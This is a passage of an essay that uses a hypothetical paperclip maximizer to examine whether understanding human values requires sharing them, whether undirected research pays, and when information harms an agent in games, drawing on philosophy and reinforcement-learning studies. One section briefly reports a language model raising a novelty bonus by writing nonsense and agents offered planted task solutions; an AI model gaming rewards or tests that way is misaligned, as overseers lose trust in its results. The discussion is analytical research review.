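A Clippy that did want the feeling of pain could run a working copy of a human mind inside itself. One participant argued that if the copy behaved exactly like a person in pain, it would be in pain, and part of Clippy would then know what pain is like. Others replied that this wouldn't change what Clippy does unless that part controlled its actions. Painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock doesn't make it swerve away from someone's head when it is thrown. Pearce can insist that Clippy as a whole still hasn't understood, but Clippy then lacks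 only a disposition to act on the pain, which it doesn't need to make predictions.

### Entering into a concern

McDowell's argument is harder for Clippy to dismiss, because it is about prediction. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), he criticised philosophers who divide a concept like cruelty into a neutral description of certain acts and a negative attitude towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "cruel" as an example of a thick concept, alongside "kind" and "tactful". Non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs, often favour the division. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* explains that, if the division works, someone could master the descriptive part without taking part in the evaluation. Clippy could then learn which acts are cruel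 as it might learn which stones are granite.

McDowell doubted that the neutral description always exists, and it is hard to find one for "cruel". A dentist may cause more pain than a bully without being cruel, while a silence, a true remark or an expensive present can be cruel. Defining cruelty as causing unnecessary suffering is not neutral, because to decide what is unnecessary one has to know what would be worth the suffering. People who use the word correctly seem to be guided by a concern for victims and by what they think of those who enjoy or ignore their pain. An outsider unaware of this concern has only a list of acts with no obvious resemblance.

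McDowell supported this with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil counts correctly in twos up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and believes he is going on in the same way. Any finite list of examples fits many rules, so the examples alone can't determine how to continue. McDowell concluded that people stay in step because they share interests and reactions, not because each has a formula in mind. People agree so completely in arithmetic that they hardly notice their reliance on these shared reactions, but the outsider notices it at the first new case of cruelty.

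McDowell requires less of an outsider than Bugmaster or Pearce does. He thinks she must try to make sense of what the insiders admire or condemn, but says she need not come to admire or condemn it herself. Williams required much the same of his imaginary observer. According to the philosopher Olle Blomberg, McDowell wanted to show that the two-part analysis fails in some cases, and that non-cognitivists need it to treat moral discussion as rational. Only the first claim is relevant to Clippy.

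One reply to McDowell is that a learner may be able to follow a pattern that nobody can put into words, as people do when they recognise a friend's face. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, can apply "cruel" to new cases much as people do. It isn't clear whether this counts against McDowell. The writing contains people's excuses, accusations and arguments about hard cases, so a model may have to represent the concern behind the word in order to predict its use. If so, McDowell is right that the concern is indispensable, but the learner only has to represent it. If a model can predict the word's use without representing the concern, he is wrong that prediction depends on it. In either case, the learner doesn't have to drop any of its own values.

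Peter Winch had already raised a similar problem about whole ways of life. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), he discussed the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the late 1920s. The Azande attributed many misfortunes to witchcraft. To identify a witch, they gave poison to a chicken, put a question to the poison, and read the answer from whether the bird lived or died. They also believed that a man inherits witchcraft from his father. It seems to follow that if one man is a witch, all the men of his clan are too, but the Azande didn't draw this conclusion.

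Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande missed the contradiction in their beliefs about witchcraft because they had no theoretical interest in the subject. Winch thought a European who presses them to resolve it is mistaken, because he treats their beliefs as a scientific theory. Likewise, someone who sees a rite for the crops only as a failed farming technique may not notice that it helps people come to terms with a harvest they can't control. Winch compared such rites with prayer.

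Winch asked the student of another society to set aside the assumption that her own idea of what makes sense will fit everything she meets. But he didn't expect her to see things exactly as the Azande did, and he suspected that this was impossible. He wanted her to extend her own outlook until it had room for theirs. Evans-Pritchard did something like this in practice. While he lived among the Azande, he kept a supply of the oracle's poison and ran his household by its answers. He reported that this worked as well as any other method he knew, though he continued to believe that witches did not exist.

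### Thinking with borrowed desires

Some philosophers believe that people do in imagination, many times a day, roughly what Evans-Pritchard did with his household. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed this simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it in 1989. According to the older theory, people predict each other by applying rough psychological laws, such as that thirsty people tend to look for water. Simulation theorists think people mostly use themselves as the model. To predict a friend's decision, a person imagines having the friend's beliefs and desires and runs her own decision-making on them. She then expects the friend to act on the result, rather than acting on it herself.

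Gordon's examples include chess players who picture the board from the other side. A player with the black pieces imagines that the white ones are hers. She then sees a threat to the white queen, which she would normally welcome, as something to avoid, and decides how she would respond.

Goldman used an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In it, two men share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the people asked, 96 per cent said the second man would be more upset. Goldman doubted that so many people know a psychological law about near misses. He thought they more likely imagine being each man and notice which case feels worse.

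This offers a way to meet McDowell's demand. An observer can imagine caring about a family's honour as her hosts do, consider a new marriage, and notice whether it now strikes her as shameful, all while keeping her own values. The chess player wants Black to win, so she imagines wanting White to win, and then makes a move for Black. If she really came to want White to win, the exercise would have defeated its purpose.

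She does have to keep her real desires out of the pretence. Goldman calls this quarantine, and people often fail at it, for example when they give a friend a present they would like themselves. Simulation theory would also lead us to expect Bugmaster's trouble imagining Clippy. He imagined caring about paperclips, but in the way he cares about things himself. He might then wrongly predict that Clippy would get bored, or grieve over one special paperclip.

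A simulator therefore does best with minds that work like its own. If Clippy put human desires through its own decision-making, it would predict that people never forget, tire or give in to temptation, so it would have to model those weaknesses separately. Critics of the theory, including Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, say that simulation cannot fully explain how people predict each other. If it did, they argue, people would make fewer mistakes about each other, because their minds work in much the same way. Many philosophers and psychologists now think that people combine simulation with general knowledge about how others behave.

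### Suspending, pretending and adopting

An agent pretends to have a value when it lets that value guide its imagined choices while its own values still guide its actual ones. An actor playing a murderer reasons as the murderer would during a scene, but he stops if another actor is really hurt. He would have no reason to stop if he had suspended his own values, let alone if he had adopted the murderer's, which would give him a reason to carry on.

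Of the writers discussed here, only Bugmaster requires an agent to suspend its own values. The agent is meant to do this so that it can judge whether a value is worth having, but it can't make that judgement with all its values suspended. Pearce requires the agent to adopt other values, since he thinks someone who fully grasps suffering comes to want it to end. Clippy wouldn't have to stop valuing paperclips beforehand. It would begin the research as a paperclip maximizer and find at some point that it cared about something else. But Pearce gives Clippy no reason to want that kind of understanding, and if Clippy could foresee the change, it would look for a way to learn about people without changing. Pearce's defender doubted that Clippy could foresee it, and also asked whether an agent that had once felt empathy could go back.

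McDowell's and Winch's arguments require at most that an agent pretend to hold the values it wants to understand. An agent can learn simple values, such as the Pebblesorters', without pretending, and the success of language models suggests that the same may be true of complicated ones. Pretence is safe only if real and pretended desires stay separate. Goldman was mainly concerned with real desires affecting the pretence, while the experiments on perspective-taking test whether pretended desires affect the agent outside it.

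## Whether research with no foreseen use pays

The paperclip maximizer needed a list of possible results, and a decision that each might change, to work out the value of the ore test. No such list existed for Bugmaster's best examples. Before anyone had the idea of a radio wave, nobody could have estimated the probability of finding one, let alone calculated how many paperclips it would add. Good's theorem is little help, because it covers only information that takes no resources to get, and research of this kind uses up steel and computing time. Should an agent with a fixed goal spend resources on research when it can't foresee a use for it?

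### Radio waves and protein colliders

Bugmaster asked how Clippy's method of choosing research would ever lead it to radio waves if it knew nothing about electricity, magnetism or light. He conceded that pure research looks like a bad investment in the short run. Improving the telegraph must once have seemed more sensible than studying a kind of light that nobody could see. But an agent that always chose to improve the telegraph instead would never have developed radio.

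His critic replied that physicists found invisible rays while working on things they already knew about. They noticed something they couldn't explain and studied it until they could, rather than running experiments at random in case such rays existed. The critic thought that running copies of Clippy with other goals was more like spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a collider for protein molecules. Existing models predict that proteins would behave in it much as any other atoms do, and nobody has seen anything to suggest otherwise.

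The history mostly supports the critic. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 after a screen near his apparatus glowed unexpectedly. Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the late 1880s to test James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which had implied two decades earlier that such waves should exist. Both men had good reason to think there was something to learn, but neither had in mind a use such as seeing broken bones or sending messages.

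Bugmaster's argument from general knowledge depends only on this much, so the critic's reply doesn't refute it. The reply is a reason against research where nothing suggests there is anything to find. Bugmaster answered that Clippy would have something to explain, namely why it makes paperclips no faster than it does, but the critic wasn't persuaded.

An agent can estimate the value of research without foreseeing the results if it has a record of similar research. Suppose Clippy has followed up 1,000 unexplained observations. Of these, 998 led to nothing useful, and two led to techniques worth 5,000 tonnes of paperclips each. The next observation is then worth about 10 tonnes on average, so Clippy should follow it up if doing so uses resources that would make less than that.

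The estimate is unreliable, though. If only one of the 1,000 had succeeded, the average would be 5 tonnes, and the difference between one success and two could easily be luck. Clippy also has to decide which past research counts as similar. The protein collider looks promising when compared with past particle physics, but hopeless when compared with past tests of things the models already predicted. And an agent that has just started doing science has no record to use.

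### Preparing for an unknown goal

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a precise version of Bugmaster's claim about general knowledge, in which an agent explores first and finds out its goal later.

Researchers usually model the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of *S* states and chooses one of *A* actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode lasts *H* steps. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), the agent first explores for a number of episodes without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen to make the task hard, and must find a plan whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible without collecting more data.

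In their method, the agent sets itself temporary goals. For each state at each step, it treats reaching that state at that step as its only goal and learns how to do so. It ignores states that it could hardly ever reach, whatever it did, because they make almost no difference to any plan. It then runs the plans it has learned, picking among them at random, and counts where each action leads. It can use these counts to plan for any reward function.

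Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, this takes *H*⁵*S*²*A*/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method with the same guarantee needs at least about *H*²*S*²*A*/ε². An agent that already knows its reward function needs only about *H*²*SA*/ε², so not knowing the goal multiplies the necessary exploration by roughly *S*, the number of states.

To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose Clippy can tip scrap into one of several machines, each of which sends it at random to one of 100 workshops. The workshops make different numbers of paperclips. To choose a machine, Clippy only needs to know the average number of paperclips each one leads to. If Clippy might later want staples, buttons or anything else, it needs to know how likely each machine is to send scrap to each workshop. Learning all these probabilities accurately enough for any goal takes about 100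 times as many trials as learning one average. The proof uses a world with many such choices.

This result counts against Bugmaster's view. Clippy knows that it wants paperclips, so it has no reason to spend resources on knowledge that would serve every other goal equally well. It can get what it needs with far fewer resources by exploring only what bears on paperclips.

But Clippy doesn't know which projects it will take up on the way to making paperclips, and each project is like a temporary goal. Jin and colleagues left open whether the extra factor remains when the agent must prepare only for a limited set of reward functions. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't. Their agent explores without seeing the reward functions, but these are fixed independently of the data, and their number is at most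 polynomial in *S*, *A* and *H*. When ε is small enough, about *H*³*SA*/ε² episodes are enough. An agent with one known reward function needs about as many in their version of the problem, where the effects of actions can change from step to step.

Structure in the world can also remove the penalty. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) makes the claim in its title for linear Markov decision processes, in which a set of known features determines both the rewards and where each action leads. An agent can therefore apply what it learns in one state to many others. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer can apply what it learns about gravity in one quarry to other quarries, because the same physical laws hold in all of them.

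Broad exploration can therefore be well worth the effort for an agent with one goal and many possible projects. However, the results don't extend to electromagnetism, because the agent in these models already has a complete list of states and actions. It doesn't know where the actions lead or what it will want, but it never comes across a kind of action it hadn't thought of.

### Actions missing from the list

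Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, removed part of this assumption. Their agent may be unaware of some useful actions, and it has an "explore" action that reveals a new one with some probability. A later version, *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014), gives the example of proving P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. A mathematician can know that finding a proof would be very rewarding without knowing what it is. In other cases, an agent that has found five actions can't tell whether there is a sixth, and it should stop looking if there isn't.

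According to *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), whether an agent can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on how its chance of a discovery changes after repeated failures. Suppose one action is left to find. If the agent has a 1/2 chance of finding it on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, its chance of still having nothing after *n* tries is 1/(*n* + 1). This shrinks towards zero, so the agent is certain to succeed eventually. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they fall so quickly that the agent has an even chance of never finding the action.

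Bugmaster thought that a machine doing enough general research would eventually find what it needed. That is true in the first kind of world but only half true in the second, and after a few failures an agent may have little idea which it is in. Even in the first kind, the search can take too long. There is still a 1 per cent chance that the agent finds nothing in 99 tries, and each try uses resources that could have gone into making paperclips.

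### What a competent agent must know

Another way to defend general knowledge is to show that a capable agent can't do without it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of the world. Some engineers have hoped to build agents that act well in many situations without learning such a model.

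Their agents receive goals made up of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another. The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, the agent can observe it fully, and there is some way of getting from any state to any other. Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who sees what the agent does for each goal can estimate the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

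√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and the agent can manage goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. With 1,001 sub-goals, it is within about 2 percentage points.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible sub-goals. Suppose a lever opens a hatch on 30 per cent of pulls, and the agent must commit to getting either at most *k* openings in 100 pulls or more than *k*. A competent agent will choose the first when *k* is well above 30 and the second when *k* is well below 30. An observer can therefore estimate how often the lever works from the value of *k* at which the agent switches, without looking inside the agent.

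Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that didn't meet the theorem's conditions. They trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model of the world, and the model improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of sub-goals.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. To choose perfectly, an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could recover even a rough model of the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

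The theorem assumes that the agent can observe its world fully. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), sets out to remove this limit. The more serious limit for Clippy is that the theorem applies to an agent that can pursue many goals, while Clippy has only one. A press that stamps out paperclips in a controlled factory needs no model of anything. But the proof needs only *n* suitable goals rather than every possible one, and a machine that mines, ships, builds and repairs in changing conditions will have many sub-goals. Such a machine probably needs a good model of its surroundings, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

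Under the theorem, a competent agent can also be ignorant of rare events. When *P* is very small, the permitted error can be larger than *P*, so an agent can be highly competent without knowing that something happens once in a million tries. Such an agent could miss an event like the unexpected glow of a screen. The theorem also concerns what a competent agent must already have learned, and the agent might have learned all of it by working on its tasks.

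### Searching for something new

In some problems, an agent does better if it stops trying to get closer to its goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested this with simulated robots in mazes. Small neural networks steered the robots, and a program bred the networks over many generations by copying the highest-scoring ones with random changes. One version scored each robot by how close it finished to the exit. A second ignored the exit and scored each robot by how far it finished from the places where other robots had ended up. A third assigned scores at random.

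| Maze | Score for nearness to exit | Score for novelty | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, the search for novelty needed about 18,000 trials on average, and the search for the exit needed about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit, while the true route first leads away from it. Robots that scored well for nearness to the exit collected in the dead ends. The novelty score gave robots no credit for finishing in a dead end where others had already finished, so the population spread until one robot reached the exit.

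Later comparisons have found the same advantage, though its size varies. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved a very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs, while the search for the exit never did. A method that rewards robots for departing from recent trends solved it in 99. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), novelty search solved one maze in only 14 of 50 runs, and a rival method solved it in 24.

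These studies support Bugmaster less than they seem to. Lehman and Stanley defined novelty as finishing in a new place, and the task was to reach a particular place, so they had already chosen a kind of novelty relevant to the task. When they removed the outer walls, robots could earn novelty points forever by wandering through the empty space outside. As with the protein collider, almost all the results are new but almost none are useful. The losing method was also a poor model of someone who wants to reach the exit. Such a person would soon stop returning to the same dead end and would explore in order to get out.

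A more recent test comes from language models trained to act as agents, for instance by writing programs or looking up answers. Some engineers add a reward for trying something new, but *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports little need for one. It compared two agents that answered questions by retrieving paragraphs. Both earned 1 point for a correct answer, and one could earn a further 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved. The agent without the bonus showed the larger gain in the range of problems it could solve.

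This result is only weak evidence against exploration, because a computer memory fault stopped the second agent's training after 700 of 1,000 steps. The model also tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem before this training began, so a bonus could add little variety. An agent already trained on a great deal of human writing may need less encouragement to explore than a robot that starts with no knowledge.

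The critic's account of X-rays depends on a different ability, that of noticing something odd and following it up. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by placing complete task solutions where language-model agents would come across them. In 97.54 per cent of its attempts at AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, one model saw a description of a command that would display the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.53 per cent. On a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution file in about 80 per cent of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent.

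Some agents may have ignored the solutions because using them looked like cheating, so the figures may exaggerate how incurious they were. But Engländer and colleagues found that the instructions that did most to make agents investigate such files also gave the best results on the original command-line tasks, where there was no solution to find. Telling agents to explore before acting raised their scores on the three original sets of tasks by 2.57 points on average.

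They also compared two copies of a model, one trained only on AppWorld tasks and the other on a broader range of command-line tasks. With solutions available in AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy completed 44.2 per cent of tasks on a single attempt and the broadly trained copy 34.5 per cent. But given ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained copy solved 69.0 per cent and the narrowly trained one 65.8 per cent. That last difference is small and comes from a single comparison, though it fits Bugmaster's picture of a specialist that is better at the usual method and slower to find another.

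### Papers, grants and patents

The best evidence that unforeseen uses are common comes from the history of science. In *The Dual Frontier*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) traced citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. About 80 per cent of the articles cited at least once were connected to a patent by a chain of citations, and 61 per cent of the patents were connected to an article. The chains were typically two to four steps long, so most of the connected articles influenced technology, if at all, through other research.

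The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a long chain of citations can link an article to a patent by chance. Suppose that five later articles cite each article, and that patents directly cite 2 per cent of articles, chosen at random. Three rounds of citation then link an article to as many as 155 others. The chance that a patent cites at least one of the 156 is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁶, or about 96 per cent, so nearly every article would be linked to a patent, whatever its content. Real citations aren't random, but a long chain is weak evidence that the first article helped to produce the invention.

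The figure also leaves out uncited articles and projects that failed before anyone wrote them up, though Clippy would have to spend resources on those too. Patents are an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a patented invention may be useless and some useful discoveries never lead to a patent.

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) instead started with grants from the US National Institutes of Health and followed them over 27 years, including those that led to nothing. About 10 per cent of the grants produced a patent directly, and about 30 per cent produced articles that patents later cited. They found no systematic difference between basic and applied grants in how likely they were to receive a patent citation.

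This is the strongest historical evidence on Bugmaster's side, because we would expect applied grants to do better if scientists could reliably foresee uses. But reviewers had already chosen these projects from a larger pool of applications, judging that there was something worth finding, as the critic said experts should. The agency also exists to improve health, so a basic project in this sample might study how cells divide, which is much closer to medicine than a randomly chosen question would be. The study can't show how the rejected proposals would have turned out, or whether companies would have made the same inventions without the research.

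Both studies count anything that was useful to anybody. Human inventors want millions of different things, so a discovery that is useless to one may be useful to another. Clippy can use a discovery only if it leads to more paperclips. A maximizer should therefore expect a lower return from a piece of general research than a whole society does. However, the physics and chemistry behind many patents would also help it run factories.

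### Curiosity as a goal and as a rule

Clippy has none of the curiosity that drives much human research, so it might do too little research with no foreseen use. In the maze studies, the robots that did best had no goal except novelty, which might seem to support this worry.

Richard Lewis, Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto gave a partial answer in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguished what makes a creature successful from what it finds rewarding. As a stand-in for evolution, they tested many reward functions in simulated creatures and picked those whose creatures ate the most food. In one experiment, boxes contained food only in the second half of a creature's life. The best reward functions rewarded opening boxes as well as eating, so the creatures already knew how to open them by the time food appeared.

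Engineers can run a similar search for curiosity. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes work by Alet and colleagues in which an outer program searches for bonuses that make agents explore well, and an inner program trains agents with each bonus. Some bonuses also worked on very different tasks. In both cases curiosity is a terminal goal for the agent, but the search selected it only because it led to something else.

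An agent may also explore without being rewarded for it. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents only to collect reward in simple gambling games and grid worlds. The agents learned to seek information only when both the world had recurring patterns and the agents could remember what had happened.

Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that agents trained to maximize their total reward failed to learn to explore when exploring meant giving up reward early on. They never accepted the early losses for long enough to learn that exploring would bring more reward later. Norman instead trained one policy only to explore and another only to use what the first had found. These agents learned by trial and error, but Clippy can reason about a benefit it has never experienced. It could therefore adopt the same division of labour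 deliberately and give part of itself the job of investigating whatever its models fail to predict.

An agent with curiosity as a terminal goal can satisfy it in useless ways. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a language model that earns a bonus for surprising text can raise its score by writing nonsense. *CDE* (2025) addresses this problem by capping the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so that novelty can never become the model's main goal.

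Clippy could limit its curiosity in the same way by treating it as a rule. It might set aside 2 per cent of its steel for investigating unexplained observations because such research has proved useful in the past, and raise or lower the share as results come in. While the research remains useful, an observer might be unable to tell Clippy from a machine that loves knowledge for its own sake. But if ten thousand investigations yielded nothing that helped it make paperclips, Clippy would use the steel for paperclips again, while the other machine would have no reason to stop investigating.

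## Whether knowing about other agents helps or harms

Surveying a hill doesn't change the ore under it, but a neighbour may behave differently once it knows that Clippy has been studying it, or even that Clippy could. Good's theorem leaves out such reactions, so it doesn't rule out harm from free knowledge of other agents. This knowledge is still often very useful, most obviously when the other agents want different things.

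### Gains from different priorities

Knowing a neighbour's goals helps Clippy even if the two never speak. If Clippy knows that the Pebblesorters want gravel from a riverbed, it can expect them to dig there and send its trucks another way. The knowledge is more useful once the two can bargain.

In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) gave business students a scoring system for a job negotiation over eight issues, including a bonus and holiday time. The candidate could earn up to 4,000 points from a high bonus and 1,600 from a long holiday. The recruiter could earn up to 1,600 from a low bonus and 4,000 from a short holiday. If they settle both issues halfway, and halfway is worth half the points, each gets 2,000 + 800 = 2,800. If the candidate takes the whole bonus and gives up the extra holiday, each gets 4,000.

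The two people can gain from this exchange only because their priorities differ, and they have to discover that difference first.

### Thinking and feeling in negotiations

In three studies with MBA students, Galinsky and colleagues tested whether negotiators do better by working out what an opponent thinks (perspective-taking) or by feeling for the opponent (empathy).

In the first, 35 pairs bargained over a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller would need a job after a long sailing trip, and the buyer needed managers. Twenty-four pairs reached a deal that included a job or some other extra term. A week later, the students filled in questionnaires about their habits. Pairs who scored higher on perspective-taking were more likely to have reached a deal, though this result was barely statistically significant.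 Pairs who scored higher on empathy were, if anything, less likely to have reached one.

In the second study, 76 new pairs played the same game. Some buyers were told to work out the seller's thoughts, interests and purposes, others to imagine the seller's feelings, and the rest to concentrate on their own role. In the third study, 73 pairs took part in the job negotiation, and the recruiters received similar instructions.

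| Instruction to the buyer or recruiter | Petrol station: pairs that found a deal | Job: recruiter's points | Job: candidate's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider your own role | 39% | 5,515 | 5,446 |
| Imagine the other's feelings | 54% | 5,092 | 6,619 |
| Work out the other's thoughts | 76% | 6,220 | 5,930 |

In the petrol station game, 19 of 25 pairs reached a deal with perspective-taking, compared with 9 of 23 under the control instruction. Perspective-taking also raised the two sides' combined score in the job negotiation. Empathy mostly helped the other side. Sellers were happiest with how empathic buyers had treated them, and candidates did best against empathic recruiters.

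The evidence that imagining the other side's thoughts works better than imagining their feelings is weaker. In the first group 76 per cent reached a deal, against 54 per cent in the second, but neither this difference nor the difference in combined points was statistically significant. The instruction to consider the seller's interests may also have worked partly as a hint, since the solution to the petrol station game lies in those interests. The recruiters' extra 705 points are few compared with the spread of scores in each group, about 2,300, though Galinsky and colleagues found them significant in a test that adjusts for the other side's score.

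There seems to be no direct replication, and related experiments have had mixed results. In *Taking the Perspective of Your Opponents to Get Favorable Coalition Outcomes* (Cantiani, Erle and Van Beest, 2023), 567 people competed for places in coalitions, and those who habitually took other people's perspective got into more coalitions and earned more. But *Measured but not induced perspective-taking predicts success in coalition Formation* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,446 people in which instructing people to take others' perspective made their offers more generous without raising their earnings. People who have the habit may also have other skills that an instruction can't supply.

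Debra Gilin, one of Galinsky's co-authors, later found that empathizing with others worked better than considering their point of view in a task that involved building a coalition. According to Scientific American, volunteers who focused on empathy doubled their chances of finding a partner. Longmire and Harrison (2018), in *Seeing their side versus feeling their pain*, pooled 304 samples from workplace research and found that seeing a colleague's point of view helps in some situations and hurts in others.

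The most relevant result for Clippy is that negotiators can gain from understanding an opponent without caring about that opponent. In *Perspective Taking as a Means to Overcome Motivational Barriers in Negotiations*, Trötschel, Hüffmeier and colleagues (2011) found that even selfish negotiators who took the other side's perspective avoided deadlock by trading one issue against another.

### When being informed is a handicap

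Suppose Clippy's truck meets a rival's truck on a narrow road. The rival wants staples. Each agent can swerve, which delays its delivery, or go straight. This is the game of Chicken, and the payoffs are tonnes of paperclips for Clippy, then tonnes of staples for the rival.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Clippy swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Clippy goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

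If neither agent can see what the other has decided, each may as well toss a coin. Against a rival that swerves half the time, Clippy expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 tonnes from swerving and ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 tonnes from going straight. The same is true for the rival, so when both toss a coin, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. This is an equilibrium, and each agent expects 2 tonnes.

Now Clippy gets a camera that shows the rival's steering wheel, and the rival knows about it. The rival locks its wheel so that it can only go straight. Clippy sees this and swerves, because 1 tonne is better than none, and the rival gets 4. Although the camera was free, Clippy ends up a tonne worse off than it would have been without it. If the rival had known that Clippy had no camera, locking the wheel would have gained it nothing, because Clippy would still have tossed its coin. The rival would have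 got 4 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 2.

Seeing the rival's move harms Clippy because the rival knows Clippy can see it. If Clippy hides the camera, the rival keeps tossing its coin, and Clippy can go straight when the rival swerves and swerve when the rival goes straight. Clippy then averages ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 tonnes, half a tonne more than it would get without the camera.

In general, if nobody else knows about the look, nobody else changes what they do, and Good's theorem applies to Clippy again. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, proved that a player in a game can't do worse in equilibrium when its own information improves and everyone else's stays the same. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, found that free information can have a negative value in games, but need not once the players' knowledge is no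 longer common knowledge.

The camera may not stay secret, however. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival discovers it and, if so, locks its wheel at every later meeting. Clippy would then lose a tonne at each meeting. With six more meetings, the expected loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 tonnes, more than the half tonne gained from a single look. An agent whose program others can read can't have a secret camera. Bostrom noted that the usual proof that information never has negative value assumes that agents "are not transparent to other agents".

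The size of the harm depends on what would have happened without the camera. Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. If Clippy already expected to be the one that swerves, it gets 1 tonne with or without the camera. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) makes the general point that when a game has several equilibria, any comparison of before and after depends on which ones the analyst picks.

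Savage defended free information by arguing that a person can always ignore it. In a game, the other players also have to believe that she will. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler discusses an example by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players each get 2 when neither knows which of two states the world is in. The second player has a safe option that suits them both. If she learns the state, one of her two other options becomes better for her. The first player expects her to take it and protects himself, which leaves him with 1 and her with at most 1.5. She could promise to ignore what she knows, but he would have no reason to believe her.

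Used-car dealers have the same problem. The economist George Akerlof pointed out in 1970 that buyers know a dealer can tell good cars from bad ones, so they may refuse to pay the price of a good one. An honest dealer can then lose a sale because of what he knows. Wheeler mentions that the dealer can solve this by sharing his knowledge, through certifying the car and offering a warranty, or by becoming as ignorant as his customers.

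People seem to understand this without any training in game theory. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, pairs of volunteers played one of two possible games, and each player could learn beforehand, for free, which one it was. Each also found out whether the other had looked. Participants recognised that openly refusing to look could make the other player more cooperative, and some refused.

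It is hard to predict whether learning will help. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, constructed games in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are the only class without these surprises, and only under certain conditions. *Positive value of information in games*, by the same group, describes a class of games in which more information benefits every player, roughly those in which one outcome is best for everybody. Clippy can therefore study agents openly when their interests coincide with its own, but it has to be more careful in games like Chicken, which mix common interests with conflict.

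### A forecast that ruins insurance

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different harm in 1971. In his case, everyone learns the same thing at the same time, so nobody has an advantage.

Suppose two farmers have fields on opposite banks of a river. They know the river will flood one bank this year, with each bank equally likely. A dry field yields 100 sacks of grain and a flooded field yields none. An extra sack matters less to a farmer the more he already has, so let his utility be the square root of the number of sacks. If each farms alone, his expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If they agree in advance to share the harvest equally, each is certain to get 50 sacks, with a utility of about 7.07.

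Now suppose a free and accurate forecast reaches both farmers before they sign. The farmer on the dry bank no longer has a reason to share, so there is no agreement. Before the forecast arrives, each farmer therefore expects only 5, and both would give up some grain to prevent it from being released. The forecast would do no harm if it came after they had signed. Even before signing, it might do more good than harm if they could use it to save the crop.

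Two paperclip maximizers in the same position would lose nothing, because they value 100 tonnes exactly twice as much as 50 and so would not have benefited from sharing.

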